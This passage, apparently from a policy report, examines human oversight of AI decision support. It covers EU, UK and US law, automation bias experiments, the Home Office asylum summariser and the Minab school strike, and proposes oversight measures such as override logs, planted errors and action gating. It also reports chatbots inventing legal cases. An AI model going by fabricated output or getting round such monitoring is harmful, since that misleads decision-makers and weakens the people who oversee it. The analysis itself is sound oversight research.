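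| Arguments for or against the answer, depending on trust (Srinivasan and Thomason) | Members of the public using Llama 3.1, 30 per group | Fell from 56% to 42% at high trust | Fell from 65% to 44% at low trust | Extra reading, plus a trust rating after every problem |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 180 online participants | Acceptance of flawed responses rose from 39% to 52% | Requests to change correct responses fell from 39% to 24% | Two questions to answer; 26 seconds less review |
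| Explanations of the verdict or of uncertainty (Warren and colleagues) | 208 online participants | No clear change | No clear change | Extra reading within a five-minute limit |

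## How does the law separate decision support from a decision?

An insurer that prints "for orientation only" above its summaries may not change how its manager reads them, but the label can still have legal effects. Under some laws, a supplier's duties depend on the purpose it declares for its software. Under others, how people reach decisions in practice matters much more than the label. Courts have also had to decide who is liable when AI output is false.

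### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

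In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to create, in which an employee signs off on whatever the software produces. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score but cited trade secrecy when she asked what had gone into it. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

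The judges ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. If the score had counted only as preparation, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it was calculated, and the bank would generally have been unable to give one.

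In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges based their ruling on SCHUFA's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority. But they didn't define how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision, and they took their description of the banks' behaviour from the German court, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. "Almost all cases" is also only an agreement rate, so it can't show that a different score would have changed the bank's answer.

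In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new wording would make it easier to justify an automated decision by pointing to a contract, but would keep the word "solely".

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts software mainly by its intended use. Annex III is a closed list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. For insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a summary of a water-damage claim falls outside it.

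Article 14 requires the companies that develop or sell a high-risk system (providers) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names, particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires the organisations that use the system (deployers) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

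Awareness is a modest goal, given how little general warnings have changed people's decisions in experiments. A provider might try to meet it with a one-sentence warning on the screen. The broader requirement that oversight be effective gives a regulator grounds to reject that, but nobody has tested this because the duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and did not change the wording of Article 14. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

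The same regulation softened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

A company can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a human will decide. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it has no effect on whether the system's purpose is on the list. It matters only as evidence for an exemption in Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the text. A listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider can rely on this if the system does at least one of four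 things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Providers assess their own products, but they must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database.

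Read literally, the text treats preparatory work as if it never materially influenced decisions, although experiments with summaries suggest that it can. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this. Preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system stay exempt only if they are genuinely separable from it and don't "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence an individual case. Splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking modules wouldn't exempt it either, because authorities would assess the modules together. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the draft requires a narrow reading of all the exemptions. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026.

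### A summary of job applications

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for one job and has a language model summarize each in half a page. The model does not score or rank the applicants. A recruiter reads the summaries and picks ten people to interview.

The European Commission's *Employment* page treats software as exempt if it extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory work, so it is unclear which of the two applies. It classes software that ranks or shortlists candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. It also classes a background check that produces risk ratings as high-risk, whatever the formal role of human review, because "in practice the system's output heavily influences which candidates advance".

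Like the database, the half-page summary ranks nobody. But a recruiter who searches the database still has to read about the candidates, while one who has a summary may read nothing else. Writing "three employers in four years" in the summary only restates the CV, but adding "frequent moves suggest limited commitment" evaluates the applicant's reliability. That fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, and profiling rules out the exemption.

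Article 22 is harder to apply. A bank's refusals can be compared with a row of scores, but prose has no pass mark, so a rejected applicant would struggle to show that the recruiter drew strongly on it. The SCHUFA ruling also concerned a separate agency whose customers couldn't explain its scores. If the employer runs the model itself, that particular gap in protection is smaller, and a court might be less willing to treat the summary as a decision. These are the likely results for three versions of the software:

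| Content of the summary | Recruiter's use of it | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, dates and qualifications in fixed fields | Finds applications, then reads them | Unlikely to apply | Probably exempt |
| Prose account of each career, without a verdict | Seldom reads anything else | Arguable if the summary largely determines who is rejected | Exemption doubtful |
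| Prose account that also assesses reliability or suitability | Seldom reads anything else | Stronger case, on the same condition | High-risk |

The third column depends on what the recruiter does, and the fourth depends mainly on what the provider intends. A provider could therefore sell a summariser in good faith as a preparatory tool, and a busy office could use it as a filter.

Many employers would paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot's provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment and the employer uses the chatbot for it anyway, the employer may take on the provider's legal obligations.

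### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To apply this test, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

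The Act clarifies the test but reduces its legal consequences. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions, provided they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, which many CVs contain or imply.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already described real involvement in its guidance on AI under the old law. It said reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation against all the available data, consider other relevant factors, and not apply it routinely.

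By that standard, the recruiter who reads only summaries is in a weak position because she hasn't considered the applications themselves. Her employer might show her written reasons for each rejection, but a log of which CVs she opened looks like better evidence after the Greenfields trial.

### Clinical software in the United States

US law draws the line between decision support and a regulated product in most detail in medicine. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that meets four conditions is not a medical device and so needs no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its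 recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The cell-counting detector in the pathology study would not qualify for the exemption because it analyses images. CORA, which shows doctors the passages behind its answers, comes much closer to qualifying.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. Partly because of automation bias, it said that software offering one specific diagnosis or treatment went beyond support, while software offering a list of options could qualify. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position, and it now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other conditions. The statute hasn't changed, so a later administration could reverse this enforcement policy.

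The old distinction was a poor guide to how much software influences doctors. In the experiment with US radiologists, a list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong advice. The revision, however, puts more weight on the doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation. The dermatologists who used CORA could review that basis, but they still often deferred to a wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it. The condition also concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a manufacturer can meet it with a well-designed list of sources even if few doctors open them.

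### Who is liable when the output is wrong

Disclaimers have given organisations little protection against claims by their own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in British Columbia in 2024, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

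The case is only indirect evidence about disclaimers, because the ruling didn't depend on one, but it does suggest that a company can't expect customers to check one part of its website against another. A disclaimer did help OpenAI in a different kind of dispute in 2025, when a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT. The judge gave weight to the warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and to evidence that the journalist who received the statement hadn't believed it. A warning may therefore protect a model's developer when the legal question is whether a reader would have taken the output as fact, but it is less likely to protect a business that gives customers wrong information about its own rules.

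Professionals can't pass the blame to the software either. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Zhang v Chen* (2024), a Canadian court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit her files after she cited fabricated cases in a child custody dispute. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that listed 1,434 cases of hallucinated legal material worldwide by May 2026. They read the sanctions as penalties for failing to verify, a failure the courts didn't excuse as a software error. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't give a lawyer a defence and may even count against her, because it means she was warned to check.

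In these rulings the courts treated the human as the decision-maker and held her, or her organisation, responsible for the decision. The insurer should expect the same. The "for orientation only" notice might help it discipline a manager who never opened the file, but it wouldn't be a defence against the claimant, who never saw the notice and whose contract is with the insurer.

### The person subject to the decision

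Most of these rules concern the people who operate the software. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for the same focus, since it usually centres on whether a judge, caseworker or recruiter exercises sound judgment. For Ji, the central question is whether the person subject to that judgment can still understand, question and influence it. The criticism also applies to Article 14, because a recruiter could be fully alert to automation bias while an applicant has no idea that a model summarised her career.

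Other provisions give rights to the applicant. Article 22 lets her contest an automated decision, and the UK's replacement does the same. Those rights no longer apply once a human is genuinely involved. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers significant decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output even if a human made them. It entitles the person affected to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Without Article 86, an employer that proved its recruiter had really made the decision would owe the applicant less explanation than one that had automated everything.

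Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 regulation didn't postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical force before then. The right also doesn't cover anyone whose case involves an exempt system, so the classification of the CV summariser matters to applicants as well as to its provider.

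These rights could catch errors that oversight misses. A recruiter can't tell from a summary that it leaves out a qualification, but the applicant would notice at once. The GDPR already entitles her to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her, and a summary of her career is personal data regardless of who made the decision. But she has to suspect that a summary exists and ask for it, probably after the job has gone to someone else.

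Ji's deeper objection is that such remedies begin too late. They help people reverse a refusal of credit or a job, but leave unquestioned the categories the institution used to assess them and the outcome they sought. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for transformative, irrevocable choices that people make knowing what alternatives they are giving up. In an illusion of opting, people appear to have such a choice while they lose the capacity to form, question and revise their aims. For example, a job-matching system might show someone only the careers it rates as realistic for her. She could apply freely for those jobs and win every appeal without learning which careers the system had left out.

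Ji proposes that institutions keep durable records of the assumptions behind recommendations, let people revisit decisions that AI influenced, and offer second chances when a recommended path fails. The argument is philosophical, with no evidence of how often people lose options this way. It would also be hard to turn into a legal test, because teachers, parents and careers advisers also narrow what people consider. The proposal for records is easier to adopt. If the employer kept each summary with the instructions that produced it, a rejected applicant could find out what the recruiter had read about her, and a court could compare the summary with her CV.

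## What happens to human oversight inside organisations?

A rule requiring human oversight protects people only if the overseer can find the software's mistakes and act on them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that governments had mostly assumed that overseers could do this. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

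Green argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. In courts and child protection, officials usually have the final say already, so restricting fully automated decisions changes little. Officials with discretion don't reliably correct the software's mistakes either. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but frequently do so to detain people the software recommended releasing.

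He also argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. The promise of a human check reassures the public, and the person doing the checking takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

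The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar position in 2016. It let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. An organisation has the same problem if it says its summaries are only for orientation but also credits them with better decisions.

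Green's evidence concerns predictive algorithms from before the spread of language models. He supports the claim about legitimacy with examples, but didn't test whether agencies would have rejected these tools without a promise of oversight. He also notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors, so oversight can work in some offices.

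### Recruiters and bankers who knew that the software discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist biased software if they knew about the bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

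A third of the professionals had no software. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Both models were conventional prediction models, not language models.

The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither one closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

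The generic model still changed who got chosen. Professionals working without software tended to favour women. Those using the fair model showed no such tendency, and those using the generic model discriminated against women. A reviewer can therefore reject nearly half of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because even a slight influence affects the outcome if it is always in the same direction. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices as much with the software as without it.

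The payment scheme gave participants a reason to tolerate the bias, since the generic model was somewhat more accurate. Because they relied so little on either model, a difference in reliance would also have been hard to detect. But employers also reward results, and the 13 professionals the researchers interviewed or invited to workshops saw their role as representing their company's interests. They asked for feedback on whether decisions had been right and for clearer guidance on when to override.

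### Asylum interviews in summary

Asylum caseworkers in the UK read interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, so their work resembles the insurance manager's. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a language model that summarises these transcripts. In two eight-week phases in 2024, caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes less on average reviewing transcripts, a 32% reduction, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. A second tool, which finds and summarises information about applicants' countries, saved 37 minutes per case.

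Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. Only 26 users who received the remaining summaries answered a survey about them, and about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple.

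The Home Office found no effect on decision quality. Quality reviewers approved similar proportions of decisions in both groups, but the evaluation doesn't say how many they checked. It examined over-reliance only through interviews, in which no caseworker felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because the Greenfields analysts also seldom mentioned their agent. Users said the summaries "orientated" them to the basis of a claim, which is the point where an interpretation could influence what they noticed next.

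The specialists protected applicants by removing the faulty summaries, but this also prevented the pilot from showing whether caseworkers would catch the faults themselves. About one summary in 11 would reach a caseworker with something wrong or missing if specialists didn't check them first, though the time spent checking would use up some of the saving. The Home Office could safely test whether caseworkers catch the faults by giving them unfiltered summaries of closed claims.

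The minister Alex Norris called the tool "an aid to case working" in an April 2026 parliamentary answer, listed as *Asylum*, and said that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. In a legal opinion described by EIN, an information service on immigration law, lawyers argue that both tools write new text for the decision-maker to consider, which goes beyond indexing or organising the sources. The two positions are compatible, because a tool with no formal authority to decide a claim can still influence the person who does.

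### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the death toll at more than 170 people, mostly students. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, several news outlets reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible and had traced the error to an outdated entry in military intelligence records.

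Klare reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System in the wider campaign to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven is a decision-support program that runs on Palantir software. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

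Accounts disagree about whether AI contributed to this strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common human error probably was. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. But IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review had listed reliance on Maven as a contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. This is a weaker finding than the headline suggests. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

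The role of Anthropic's Claude, which ran within the system, is also unclear. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that it did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Officials have said that humans approve all targets, according to Newser's *Outdated data may be behind US strike on school*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a human had made the final decision. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, so Petraeus's belief was unconfirmed.

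Even if a human approved the strike, that would not show how much control the person had. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but Semafor explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the analyst's note had been missed and that the military's systems didn't communicate with one another. Someone who approved the target without that note would have had formal authority but very little of the information needed to use it.

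A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target may have had a longer review, because many people can work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. For anyone to judge the assurance that a human decided, investigators would need to publish how long the reviewer had, whether the screen showed how old the intelligence was, and how often reviewers rejected a target.

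### How review becomes approval

An institution can leave a reviewer's job description unchanged and still turn her into someone who merely approves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, to avoid this, an overseer must be able to see what the system did, have enough attention to follow it and the expertise to judge it, and work for an employer who rewards her for finding problems. The paper draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment.

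Time is usually the first of these that reviewers lose. At the speeds in the Home Office pilot, a caseworker who did nothing else for seven hours could review about six transcripts without summaries and eight or nine with them. If managers raised her target to nine, she could meet it only by relying on the summaries, and going back to a full transcript would put her behind. The evaluation doesn't report that the Home Office raised any targets, but an organisation that buys software to save time will be tempted to raise them.

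Repetition also makes people less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who have to authorise an AI agent's steps one after another. They cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible when the agent is usually right.

The reviewer may then lose the skill that made her review useful. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators who seldom do a task by hand must take over when the machine fails, often when the task is hardest. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured what may be an example among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software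 for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it in the three months after.

That is a drop of about a fifth, but loss of skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with the software. Tired doctors might miss more growths even if their skills were intact.

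Ibrahim and colleagues note that losing a skill can be acceptable, as with mental arithmetic, which matters less now that people have reliable calculators. They argue that language models are different because they are less reliable and affect broader abilities, such as critical reasoning, that people need to judge the models' output. Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it doesn't rule it out.

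### Logging overrides

Research offers organisations limited help in designing oversight. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of this research is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments. The simplest oversight design records how often people reject the software's recommendation.

Courts and agencies already produce such records, and researchers have used them to study American judges. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching how the rate changes as reviewers tire or cases become more complex. Logging is therefore a tested way to detect patterns, but the studies of judges don't show that it improves decisions.

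In the earlier example of 100 insurance claims, the AI was wrong on 20. The table shows how often the manager and three other invented reviewers would override it:

| Reviewer | Overrides | AI was wrong | AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 13 | 6 | 7 | 79% |
| A reviewer who overrides only errors | 13 | 13 | 0 | 93% |
| Tosses a coin when she disagrees | 15 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
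| Never changes her own answer | 30 | 10 | 20 | 70% |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, but one makes far better decisions. The reviewer with the highest rate makes the worst decisions. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, since the software could be excellent or the reviewer could be approving everything.

Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement between human reviewers and the software as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that this encourages more overrides without improving them, and that an agency that expects to need many overrides should fix the algorithm or stop using it. A sudden change in the override rate is more informative. If the rate halves while the software stays the same and cases get harder, a supervisor has good reason to review the case files.

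An override log also misses errors in summaries, because a caseworker who accepts a misleading account of an interview has no recommendation to reject. Records of which pages she opened and how long she spent on them would help more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a caseworker could leave a transcript open without reading it.

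### Planting known errors

An employer can measure vigilance more directly by inserting errors and counting how many a reviewer catches. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The experiments with flawed diagnoses also planted errors, so this is a tested way to measure over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they don't test whether this would keep reviewers alert.

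The measurements are rough unless the employer plants many errors. If a manager catches 12 out of 20, her true detection rate could be from about 40% to 80%. The planted errors also have to resemble the software's own, because a manager might catch every wrong date and still miss a summary that leaves out a surveyor. She may also read more carefully when she knows that some files are tests.

The employer must correct each planted error before it affects anyone. That is easy with closed insurance claims, but planting errors in live asylum decisions is dangerous because an error left uncorrected could send a person back to persecution.

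### A second review without AI

A second person could decide a sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. Some fields already use independent review. For example, two radiologists read each mammogram in many European breast-screening programmes. Mitchell and colleagues propose second checks of consequential actions by agents and audits of past decisions, but they report no trial of either.

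The disagreement rate in such a review needs to be compared with how often two managers disagree when both work without summaries. If they disagree on 15% of claims, and the second manager disagrees with 20% of the rulings that colleagues made with summaries, only five percentage points could be due to the software. The direction of the disagreements matters too, because a summary that causes as many wrong payments as wrong refusals would barely change the total number of refusals.

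A second reviewer who consults the same model may repeat its false consensus. The Minab case suggests that she also needs different evidence, since a second officer working from the same outdated record would probably have approved the same target. An independent check would have required recent satellite images or the analyst's missing note.

### Decisions reserved for unaided judgment

Organisations could also keep AI out of some decisions. To preserve people's skills, Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt how well this would work. After the software was introduced, doctors in the study still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. If loss of skill was the cause, having the software available for the rest may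 have been enough to change their habits.

Reserving some decisions for people working without AI means more mistakes when the AI's advice is good. The insurance manager gets 70% of her rulings right alone and 79% with AI, so keeping one claim in ten free of AI would lead to about one fewer correct ruling in every hundred claims. But the insurer would have a manager who still reads whole files. If it chose those claims at random, it could also fairly compare decisions made with and without the software.

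Choosing the most serious cases instead for people to decide without AI would make sense if the AI were unreliable on them or if fairness required human judgment, but it would be a mistake if the AI helped most on those cases. For example, an asylum claimant benefits little from preserving a caseworker's skills if an unaided caseworker is more likely to wrongly refuse her claim.

### The power to stop a system

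Catching errors helps little if nobody can act on the results. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. They said officials had ignored these warnings for "expediency". If that is right, the platform had flagged the outdated intelligence, but officials could continue without rechecking it.

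A stricter design would block the next step until someone had verified the intelligence. Mitchell and colleagues call this action gating and propose it for consequential steps by AI agents. But people will look for a way around a gate that stops too many sound decisions. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could be good at noticing that a record is ten years old, but it is not publicly known whether the new checks have prevented any errors.

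Specialists in the Home Office pilot had a smaller version of this power, since they could remove a summary before it reached a caseworker. The pilot showed that this check is workable for a few hundred cases. It had no comparison group with unchecked summaries, so we can't tell from it how many bad decisions the specialists prevented.

Green wants the power to apply before an agency adopts a system. He proposes that the agency justify its choice in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. The process would have to account for models that suppliers update every few months. An agency could repeat the review after each major update, or decide in advance when to suspend a system, for example if an audit finds serious omissions in more than 3% of a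 summariser's summaries.

To stop using the software, an organisation also needs a way to do the work without it. If an insurer has doubled its managers' caseloads because of the software, switching it off would leave half the claims waiting, which would give the person with the authority to stop it a strong reason not to.
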